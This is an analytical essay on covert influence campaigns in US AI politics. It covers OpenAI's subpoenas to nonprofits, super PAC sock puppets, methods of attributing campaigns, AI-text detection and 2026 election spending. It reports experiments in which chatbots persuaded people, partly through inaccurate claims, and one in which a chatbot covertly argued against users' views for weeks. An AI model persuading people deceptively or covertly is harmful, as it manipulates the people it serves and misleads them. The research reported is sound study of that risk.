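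Republicans have kept asking for investigations. In 2026, according to Fox News, Senator Tom Cotton urged the department to investigate groups that had protested against data centres and AI development and were supported by the activist Jodie Evans and her husband, Neville Roy Singham. These are far-left activist groups rather than AI safety organisations, so even proof that China had directed them would be weak evidence about AI safety researchers. The July request from the Office of Rep. Lance Gooden referred more vaguely to "obscure funding streams".

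### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used the courts to investigate whether nonprofits that criticised it had a hidden sponsor. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, was suing OpenAI over its move towards a for-profit structure. OpenAI suspected that some nonprofits opposing the move were coordinating with Musk or taking his money. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence.

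*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's Nathan Calvin received two subpoenas in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), a man knocked on Tyler Johnston's door on 19 August with documents for The Midas Project, where Johnston was the only employee.

In the subpoenas, OpenAI asked for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. The subpoenas covered Meta because Musk had invited Zuckerberg earlier that year to join a bid for OpenAI. But OpenAI also wanted The Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation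 advocates with subpoenas*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoena was routine. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI was entitled to ask about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He added that having a sheriff deliver it was standard, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, the bill Encode supported.

Some of this is persuasive, since Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit and Musk had funded AI safety work, including a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for apparently independent support. But the other six groups had no part in the case, and OpenAI could have tested its suspicion by asking about money from Musk and contacts with him, without also asking which reporters and legislators Johnston had been talking to.

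Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation denied taking Musk's money. Johnston added that his group had said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. No public evidence shows that Musk funded any of the three.

The recipients called the subpoenas intimidation because small nonprofits have little of the time and legal help needed to answer them. The timing made them more suspicious. The San Francisco Foundation received its subpoena after leading a petition that asked California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring, and Encode received one while legislators were still debating SB 53. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover The Midas Project because of news about the dispute. Some OpenAI employees were uneasy too, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission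 alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The demands went well beyond what OpenAI needed to find out whether Musk was funding the recipients, though none of this proves that it meant to silence anyone.

People with money, legal powers and a strong motive have spent several years looking for evidence that someone secretly runs the AI safety movement. The concentrated funding they complain about is documented, largely because the donors publish their grants. They also found one populist group that told its supporters too little about its origins. Most of the other activity they point to is advocacy by organisations that use their own names, and they have insinuated but not shown that somebody directs it all.

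## Tracing a campaign to its sponsor

Both critics and allies of AI companies tend to blame a suspicious campaign on whichever sponsor they already suspected. Attribution means establishing who ran a campaign, who paid for it and who knew of it, and an investigator can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

### Five links

A case against the sponsor of a commercial campaign usually requires evidence of five things: that the content is inauthentic (fake or hiding its origin), that a particular operator made it, that a vendor, such as a marketing agency, employed the operator, that a client paid the vendor, and that the client knew what the vendor was doing.

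Suppose an investigator is 80% sure of each link, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that the content is inauthentic and that the investigator has found the right operator is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Adding the vendor lowers the figure to 51%, the payment to 41%, and the client's knowledge to 33%. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale the British government uses to put probabilities into words. On that scale 80% to 90% is "highly likely" and 25% to 35% is "unlikely", so an accusation can be unlikely to be right even when each of its five links is highly likely. At 90% per link, the whole chain has a 59% chance of being right.

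In practice, the links are rarely equally strong, and one record can establish several at once. An invoice showing that a client paid an agency for named fake accounts would establish every link from the operator to the payment. A weak final link also doesn't weaken the earlier ones. In the example, the content is still 80% likely to be inauthentic even if nobody finds out who paid for it.

A client's knowledge of a campaign is often a matter of degree. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Jason Healey devised to rate governments' responsibility for cyberattacks. A government may ignore an operation, encourage it, shape it through informal contacts, coordinate it, order it or run it with its own staff. Officials may also act without their government's approval. The same distinctions apply to companies and super PACs. A client who asks a contractor for favourable coverage and never asks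 how the contractor gets it is partly responsible, though less so than one who orders fake reporters.

Intelligence agencies also say how far they trust their own evidence. American agencies rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from how likely they think something is. In January 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidency, while the National Security Agency agreed with only moderate confidence. Other organisations merge confidence and probability into one scale. In a comparison by Smith and colleagues, a score of 70 out of 100 counts as "high confidence" in Microsoft's system but as "medium" in a common format for sharing threat data. Readers therefore need a company's own definition to interpret "high confidence" in its report.

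### How each kind of evidence fails

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual, and adds a legal and ethical assessment of whether naming a culprit is justified. It also distinguishes between evidence from open sources, company data and classified intelligence. Microsoft used this framework to attribute an operation against the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, according to PDRI's *Attribution framework used by Microsoft*.

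Most investigators outside companies and governments have only open sources, so they often repeat somebody else's conclusion. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited an attribution made by others and ten added evidence to an existing one. Pamment and Smith also warn that researchers who depend on a platform for information are unlikely to contradict it. Journalists who wrote that the data centre cartoons came from China were mostly repeating OpenAI's judgement, so more articles of this kind don't strengthen the evidence.

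**Technical traces** include domain registrations, server addresses and tracking codes. The redirect links that exposed Urban Legend were unusually good evidence because the agency needed them to work out whom to pay. Many other traces appear on thousands of unrelated sites. Smith and colleagues examine a Russian site that shares a server address with about 1,700 others and renews its free security certificate roughly every 90 days. They acknowledge that honest sites do both. The certificate is almost useless as evidence because its provider issued 90-day certificates to everybody.

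The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, used a better method to find new sites that the Russian state broadcaster RT set up after the European Union banned it. The institute counted a site only if at least two technical signs matched, such as a server address and a Google Analytics account. Even a good match usually identifies whoever built or manages a site, not the client. Johnston noticed that Leading the Future's websites resemble those of Targeted Victory's other clients, but this adds little, because it is already publicly known that the firm's co-founder runs the super PAC.

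**Behaviour and timing** can show that accounts are working together, as in the burst of posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act. But people also copy one another, and different operators use the same methods. A suspect's track record makes their involvement only slightly more plausible and doesn't prove it. For example, Patrick Hynes, the public relations executive whose firm probably ran or supplied Acutus, had co-founded a New Hampshire news site with other Republican operatives in 2010.

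Investigators are also better at recognising culprits they have studied before. Pamment and Smith caution that Russia's large share of public attributions partly reflects how familiar its methods have become. Johnston, who has spent months studying Targeted Victory, will notice its clients and former staff more readily than another firm's. A large consultancy has so many clients and former staff that many Republican campaigns will have some connection to it.

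**Context** mainly means asking who benefits, but many people usually do, and an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's work. In a hypothetical case from Pamment and Smith's report, close to the real one of Acutus, a researcher traces suspicious accounts to a web domain owned by a public relations company, then finds a relevant contract mentioned on the company's website. Of the open-source evidence, the technical part gets "high" confidence and the behavioural and contextual parts get "medium". The high grade should apply only to the company's role, because a contract or client list shows only that a client bought something, which may have had nothing to do with the accounts.

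**Financial records** are often the strongest evidence but also the hardest to get, according to Smith and colleagues. Public records tend to show only part of the chain of payments. American Resolve's tax filings show how much it paid Targeted Victory, but not who supplied the money. A super PAC's filings name the vendors it pays but may omit the subcontractors those vendors hire.

**Leaks and admissions** can establish links that other evidence can't. But a leak can be fake, and people who admit something choose how much to admit. For example, Leading the Future acknowledged in its statement about Acutus that a vendor had a role, but didn't name the vendor.

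Transformer reports that Build American AI made a similar admission in June 2026, acknowledging that an "outside vendor" was behind several of the anonymous X accounts that Taylor Lorenz and The Midas Project had exposed. It is now documented that a contractor for Build American AI ran sock puppets, and the case no longer depends on who had shared the accounts' posts. Transformer doesn't list which accounts the admission covered, so the contractor's responsibility for John Doomer's rifle picture is only "indicated". Nothing published shows that Build American AI asked for that picture or knew of it. But this was the second time in about six weeks that the network had blamed a contractor for fake identities, so it was either supervising its contractors badly or knew more than it said.

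When evidence is this scarce, investigators may be tempted to conclude more than it supports, a risk Palmertz noted when presenting a later version of the framework. The best protection is to combine several independent kinds of evidence, because a chain of associations can look like a lot of evidence but is only one kind.

### What an AI detector can settle

Pangram classified about 65 of the 94 articles on Acutus as fully AI-generated, 26 as partly AI-generated and three as human-written. This is excellent evidence that AI was used to write articles on the site, since Pangram would be unlikely to flag so many by mistake if people had written all 94. It doesn't help identify the site's sponsor.

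Independent tests have found very few such errors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages, including 300 news articles. Only Pangram could keep its false-positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, at or below 0.5% without missing much AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives in 200 texts. Epoch AI found none in 495 passages by 99 writers, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

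In the largest test, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's commercial model on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI-generated text. The model flagged two pages as AI-generated. Pangram's free, open model flagged 1,593 of the same pages, so it matters which version an investigator uses. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the commercial detector wrongly labelled 0.3% of applicants from before ChatGPT as AI users. Each applicant had submitted at least five essays, so the rate per essay was probably lower.

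The expected number of mistakes is the false-positive rate multiplied by 94. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − rate)⁹⁴.

| False-positive rate | Basis | Expected mistakes in 94 articles | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Commercial model, old web pages | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | Commercial model, applicants | 0.28 | 25% |
| 0.5% | Limit used by Jabarian and Imas | 0.47 | 38% |
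| 7.9% | Open model, old web pages | 7.4 | Over 99.9% |

A reputable site with 94 human-written articles would therefore probably have none flagged, or perhaps one. Acutus had about 65 in the "fully AI-generated" category alone. Even at the open model's much higher error rate, only seven or eight of the 94 human-written articles would be flagged.

The best objection is that the errors may not be independent. Visokay and colleagues found that the open model's mistakes clustered on particular sites, perhaps because something in a site's template triggered them. One site could then have dozens of false positives while most have none. But the commercial model made so few mistakes across all 20,100 pages that there can't be many such sites. Acutus's code and editing records also show that its software drafted articles.

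AI use is less certain in the 26 partly flagged articles. The admissions study found that Pangram's error rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use, although Epoch AI, testing a later version, got no such verdicts on human text. Light AI editing can also trigger a flag, so some of the 26 may have begun as a person's draft. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of them after an AI model lightly revised them.

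The three articles that passed as human-written may also be AI-generated, because it is easier to get AI text classified as human than the reverse. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 10% of the AI passages that imitated a particular author's style. A tester at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, got AI text past Pangram 86% of the time in a set designed to exploit its weakness in handling rhyme and repetition. Detectors also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero, a rival detector, classified 108 of 500 articles as human-written after Pangram had labelled them AI-generated. Both detectors rarely flag text from before ChatGPT, so more of these disagreements probably come from GPTZero missing AI text than from Pangram flagging human text.

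Pangram's flags and the site's code establish how Acutus produced most of its articles, but not who paid for them. Pangram would have given the same results whether the client was a drug makers' trade group or a super PAC, or if there was no client. AI text also doesn't show that a site is deceptive. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Most of their owners were presumably just saving time. Acutus was deceptive because it called its articles independent journalism and requested interviews in the name of an invented reporter.

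### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Johnston and other critics call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", while OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the group. Much of the disagreement comes from treating separate claims as one. OpenAI's president could fund the group, and an OpenAI executive could have helped create it, without the company funding it or controlling what it does now.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Fortune (2025) reported his backing when the network launched. The donation shows that one of OpenAI's most powerful people wanted the group to succeed, but it is not evidence that the company paid. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Brockman somewhat blurred that distinction in February 2026, when he told *WIRED* that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. Teddy Schleifer, a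 *New York Times* reporter quoted in Obsolete, pointed out that a company can disown an executive's personal donation or take credit for it, whichever is convenient.

Chris Lehane's role implicates the company more directly, because influencing policy is his job at OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he, Brockman and a lobbyist for Andreessen Horowitz took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies. OpenAI has confirmed that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it had given the network no funding "or any support", unless it regards Lehane's advice as private too. People in AI policy circles also believe that he chose Josh Vlasto to co-lead the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, but it remains unproven.

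OpenAI published its fullest denial on 1 June 2026, after employees had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that OpenAI has never donated to a super PAC and does not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations". A false statement this specific would be risky because employees who knew better could expose it. But OpenAI is an interested party, and its statement leaves out Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC. The denial of super PAC donations also didn't cover Build American AI, though OpenAI later denied donating to that group too.

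The best evidence against the denial is still Nathan Leamer's text message of 3 May, in which he named OpenAI as a funder of Build American AI. But he later explained that Moffatt and Vlasto "run LTF which funds my crew", which makes it more likely that he meant Brockman's donation to Leading the Future (LTF). His remark that the corporate funders "all have a say" describes influence rather than control. Without a bank record or donor list, company funding remains an allegation, though a more serious one than most.

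The network's changes of position also suggest that OpenAI may be influencing it. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too. Leading the Future spent millions against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, but later supported the act, an AI safety law that OpenAI had praised. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a major donor to the network, had opposed both measures, so the network was moving away from that donor and towards OpenAI's position. Smith and colleagues treat messages that change along with a government's as a possible sign that the government is shaping an operation, and the same reasoning applies to a company.

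The shift could have other explanations, however. SB 315 had already passed when Build American AI endorsed it, so the group gave up little by supporting it, and hostility to all AI laws could lose votes in the approaching election. The network also kept funding candidates who opposed strict regulation. The shift is a reason to suspect that OpenAI influences the network, but it isn't enough to show that OpenAI gives the network instructions.

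Many people in Washington don't distinguish OpenAI from the super PAC Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. His account is evidence of the group's reputation, but not of who controls it. The confusion could help OpenAI when the super PAC frightens a legislator and hurt it when a contractor's fake accounts are exposed. Donor records for Build American AI, or messages between Lehane and Vlasto since the launch, could settle most of the remaining questions.

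### Real people mistaken for fakes

Investigators trying to expose fake accounts sometimes accuse real people. In April 2018 British officials cited a Twitter account called @Ian56789 as a Russian bot. Sky News then interviewed the Briton who ran it. He posted very often and his opinions resembled the Kremlin's, so the behavioural and contextual evidence fitted both a bot and a real person with strong opinions and plenty of free time.

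Hamilton 68, a website run by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, led to a larger error. From 2017 it tracked about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance linked to Russian influence, but it did not publish the list. Many journalists called the accounts Russian bots. Twitter worked out which accounts were on the list, and internal emails made public in 2023 showed that its staff thought many belonged to ordinary people. The Alliance replied that it had never said Russia controlled all of them and that reporters had oversimplified. Twitter's staff and the Alliance could both be right, since reporters could not check what they were repeating without the list.

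A campaign can also mix real and fake participants. Pamment and Smith describe a Facebook group that a hostile operator created in 2018 to promote a demonstration. By the time Facebook removed the group, hundreds of people with a sincere interest had signed up.

Suspicion has already fallen on real people in the AI debate. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, some people suggested that his warning had reached its huge audience through an astroturf campaign. Obsolete answered that no such campaign could get 100 million views in a day. A better answer is that Coxon is a real person whose career anyone can check, although somebody could still have helped to promote his post. Logan Dobson similarly claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of Humans First protesters were AI-generated.

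Such errors can help the operators of real campaigns. Once people expect fakes everywhere, an operator can dismiss genuine critics as bots without answering them, and people who have seen several false accusations may ignore a true one. Operators can also encourage this suspicion themselves. Shortly before the 2018 American midterm elections, a website claiming to speak for Russia's Internet Research Agency boasted of secretly influencing the vote. Facebook later called this tactic "perception hacking", because the boast could damage trust in the election even if the operation had achieved almost nothing. On a small forum, a rumour that some members are paid plants could do similar damage, and would take much less effort than planting anyone.

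### The main cases, link by link

The grades below apply only to the supposed client in brackets. If the client named were OpenAI instead of Leading the Future or Build American AI, the last two grades in those rows would fall to "alleged". "Client knew" means the client knew about the fakery or concealment. "Unknown" means nobody has published evidence worth grading.

| Campaign (supposed client) | Fake or concealed | Operator | Vendor | Client paid | Client knew |
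|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition (OpenAI) | Indicated | Documented | Indicated | Documented | Indicated |
| Influencer videos (Build American AI) | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Indicated |
| Acutus's AI articles (Leading the Future) | Documented | Indicated | Documented, but unnamed | Indicated | Alleged |
| Anonymous X accounts (Build American AI) | Documented for several | Unknown | Documented, but unnamed | Indicated | Alleged |
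| AI OVERWATCH Act posts (Nvidia) | Indicated | Unknown | Alleged | Alleged | Unknown |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns (Nvidia) | Indicated | Documented | Documented | Alleged | Unknown |
| Data Center Bandwagon (Chinese provincial governments) | Documented | Indicated | Indicated | Alleged | Unknown |
| Humans First (Center for AI Safety) | Indicated, in part | Documented | None | Documented, as a loan | Indicated |

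## Whether the campaigns change opinion or policy

Knowing who paid for a campaign doesn't show whether it worked. A campaign has reach if people see its content, it persuades if some of them change their minds, and it has a political effect if it changes a vote, a bill or an official's decision. People can see a campaign's content without being persuaded by it. A campaign can also have a political effect without persuading the public, since a legislator who fears a super PAC may drop a bill even if the super PAC hasn't changed any voter's mind.

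Reach is the easiest of the three to measure, and the Breakout Scale measures little else. But a view may last one second, one person may account for several views, and many viewers already agree or pay no attention. Reach mainly sets an upper limit on how many people a post can persuade. Spending is an even worse guide, because sponsors also pay for messages that fail. Build American AI's supporter list cost about a dollar per name, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people changed their minds.

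### Persuasion in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can measure persuasion by choosing at random who receives a message and comparing those people with others who don't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment on AI and political views. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In the experiment, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

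In the average condition, the conversation moved agreement 9.4 points more than in a control group. Many small shifts can produce that average, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people switched sides. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Tailoring the argument to the individual ("microtargeting"), one of the most common fears about AI propaganda, added less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

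Extra training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the one predicted to be most persuasive was sent. This raised the effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. An operator can therefore get this effect without a leading company's best model or its permission.

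The more persuasive models were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions designed to persuade most, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, but about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

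A later study by the same team, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare. AI was still more persuasive by 4.6 points. Its advantage over debaters who had also received coaching vanished when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, so it seems to win by supplying more information than a person can type.

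In a follow-up with participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operator who wants to change an election or a vote in Congress would therefore need to reach people shortly before the vote or contact them repeatedly.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore flood a legislator's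 office with letters without winning over any opponents, and a poll would show no change.

### From paid conversations to the feed

The campaigns against AI safety groups used posts, short videos, articles and comments, and none is known to have used long conversations with voters. In the 2025 study, a 200-word written message was much less persuasive than a conversation, though the published comparison implies that it still moved agreement by about 7 points. But the participants were taking a paid survey and had a reason to read to the end, while someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for two seconds.

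*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test of AI persuasion outside a survey. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

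The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the message, although the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily and added features to encourage it. But even those who did shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, paid for the study. An alarming result would have been more useful to a donor worried about AI, so the funder's interest doesn't explain the small effect.

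Build American AI's lifestyle videos, which contained only a little politics, resemble the hidden messages more than the open conversation. Followers may trust the creators more than they would trust a new chatbot, so the effect could be larger than in the experiment. But there is no good reason to expect an effect near the 9 points in the 2025 study.

Opposing comments under a post may reduce support for its cause even as they increase engagement. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026), about a million Facebook users saw posts by a racial justice organisation with no comments, supportive comments, opposing comments or one of each. Supportive comments made little difference. Opposing ones increased comments, reactions and shares by about 43%, which an inexperienced campaigner might have mistaken for success. But in a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments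 made people's attitudes less favourable to the cause and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

These comments came from real users, so Donati and Song did not test astroturfing. But a reader who can't tell a fake comment from a real one should react much the same way. If so, a few hostile sock puppets under a safety group's posts could reduce its support somewhat, while fake praise under a company's posts would mostly waste money. The effect of simpler tricks is doubtful. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), users who received symbolic awards on Reddit, some from openly labelled bots, did not become more active.

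The effect of discovering the deception is less clear. Participants in the chatbot experiment were not told about the hidden messages, but they rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their stated trust in it did not fall measurably. DiGiuseppe and Robison, cited by Velez and colleagues, found that chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues report that studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. This suggests that exposing a hidden motive hurts a campaign more than exposing its use of AI. For Acutus, the connection to a super PAC's contractor was probably more damaging than the use of software to write the articles.

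### Opinion on AI and data centres

Americans were already wary of AI in the first half of 2026. In a May poll by Siena and the *New York Times*, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 16% of registered voters called AI mostly good, 35% mostly bad and 45% neither. Democrats were more negative than Republicans, but only 22% of Republicans chose "mostly good". A single poll doesn't show whether worry was rising, and polls that ask different questions can't be combined to show a trend.

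Opposition to data centres is easier to track because the University of Pennsylvania polled Americans about it twice. In February and March, 49% opposed new data centres in their area. Walker reported that 61% did by early August. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found 70% opposed, but its question may have been worded differently, so the higher figure doesn't show a further rise.

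The timing doesn't support the claim that Chinese accounts caused this increase. The posts that Darren Linvill found all dated from January, so any effect they had should mostly have appeared in the first survey, not in the later rise. X gave no dates for the rest of the activity, so some of it could have come later. But the effect required is also implausibly large. A rise of 12 points among about 270 million US adults is roughly 32 million people, so each of X's 200 accounts would have had to turn an average of about 160,000 people against local data centres.

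The timing fits better with the claim that AI safety donors caused the rise. Humans First started early in 2026 and was protesting against data centres by the summer, but its Kenilworth protest was small and joined a fight that residents had already begun. Opponents in the Gallup poll mainly cited the environment and their quality of life, whereas the donors' main concern is that AI could escape human control. The donors had also been funding AI safety work for about a decade, and that long-running funding doesn't explain a sudden change in five months. Jacob Coxon's resignation, the event that most helped the safety groups' message, came in September, after both surveys.

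Higher electricity bills and plans for more data centres are a more likely cause, though the two surveys can't prove it. Comparing places would be a better test. The Future of Life Institute began its advertising campaign in five states, so a researcher could check whether worry about AI grew faster there than in similar states without the advertisements.

Industry groups were advertising in the same months, and opinion still moved against them, though their campaigns may have slowed the change. In late August, Walker reported a YouGov survey in which 24% of Americans said new data centres were good for the country and 47% said they were bad.

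### Money in the 2026 elections

The 2026 midterm elections are a useful comparison, because AI donors spent far more on them than anyone is known to have spent on fake reporters or sock puppets. This was mostly open spending and not a covert operation, although some of Public First Action's donors remain unnamed. Koltai used federal filings to trace what the two main networks gave their super PACs:

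| Super PAC | Voters or candidates | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Democratic | $20 million | Leading the Future |
| American Mission | Republican | $20 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy | Democratic | $15.4 million | Public First Action |
| Defending Our Values | Republican | $7.9 million | Public First Action |
| Public First PAC | Both | $1 million | Public First Action |

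The terms of Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action bar its use on elections. The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work, leaving more of its other donors' money for elections.

The disclosure is also incomplete. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a May complaint to the Federal Election Commission accusing Think Big and American Mission of paying for services through shell companies to hide their spending. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. The network did not answer Sledge's request for comment. If the allegation is true, the public knows the donors but not the vendors, whose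 names investigators need to connect a super PAC to a contractor's fake accounts.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores ran for the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district and lost to Micah Lasher in June.

Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but it's impossible to tell from one race whether its money was the reason. Both networks were spending, and voters had many other reasons for their choice. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As the losing candidate, he had an obvious reason to say so, but an assembly member's AI law would plausibly have received much less attention without a $21 million fight over it.

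Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates, and found that both networks contradicted themselves about President Trump and often left AI out of their advertisements. In Texas, for example, Public First Action's money helped pay for advertisements that supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred without mentioning AI.

Advertisements like these can't change anyone's opinion of AI regulation. If they work, they help elect a politician who knows which donors helped and may want their support again. A candidate's victory therefore doesn't show that voters share the donors' views on AI regulation.

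A super PAC can win nearly all its races by mostly backing candidates in safe seats. If it backs 90 candidates in safe seats and ten in close races, and loses nine of the close ones, it still has a win rate of 91%. According to White, the AI and crypto super PACs won every safe race they entered. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

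In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones, so about 73% of the money was spent on losing sides. These figures combine two industries, so they can't be used to judge Leading the Future alone. The AI super PACs' largest general election bet, in South Carolina, also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

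Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost. Public First overstated the case when it called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, because many of these Republicans would have lost anyway in a bad year for their party. Donors also put more money into races they fear losing, so a poor record in close races doesn't show that the money was useless. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it.

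The evidence of a backlash is better. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and put spending on the advertisements at about $60 million. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats or their allies mentioned Big Tech. One of the new advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a candidate in North Carolina, because an AI super PAC supported her. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep using this message. Its count shows that many campaigns expected the message to work, but not that it won them votes. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also concluded that opposition to data centres had helped shape important races.

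Opponents could attack Buckhout over the super PAC's support because the support was public. This gives sponsors a reason to hide their role, and it also makes exposure more damaging.

### Effects on legislation

The hidden campaigns have had few visible successes in legislatures. Florida's data centre bill passed its committee almost unanimously despite the influencers' posts, and OpenAI's child-safety coalition brought the company bad publicity. The clearest change came from an open campaign, which warned that California's SB 1047 could send people to prison. Legislators then removed the bill's perjury provision.

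These cases don't prove that hidden campaigns fail, because a successful one might never come to light, and a legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no vote to count. Leading the Future may have deterred legislators in this way. *The Influence Machine*, an article on Substack, cites a LessWrong analysis which reported that the network wanted to "make an example" of Bores, and that people in Washington were advising members of Congress not to take positions in favour of AI safety. The claim about Congress is only an allegation, since it is third-hand and comes from people who sympathise with Bores. But the strategy makes sense, because a super PAC that spends $10 million against one candidate can also frighten many others at no extra cost.

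Leading the Future's network can influence politicians without spending its money. Bot Mutiny reports that the network still had $34 million in late October, after spending only $7.4 million on the general election. A politician considering an AI bill has to take that $34 million into account. The November results may have made the threat of that spending less frightening, since many candidates campaigned against the technology industry and won.

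### Costs to the people targeted

Polls and election results also don't measure how a campaign affects the people it attacks. An organisation can lose months of work to a campaign even if it changes nobody's opinion.

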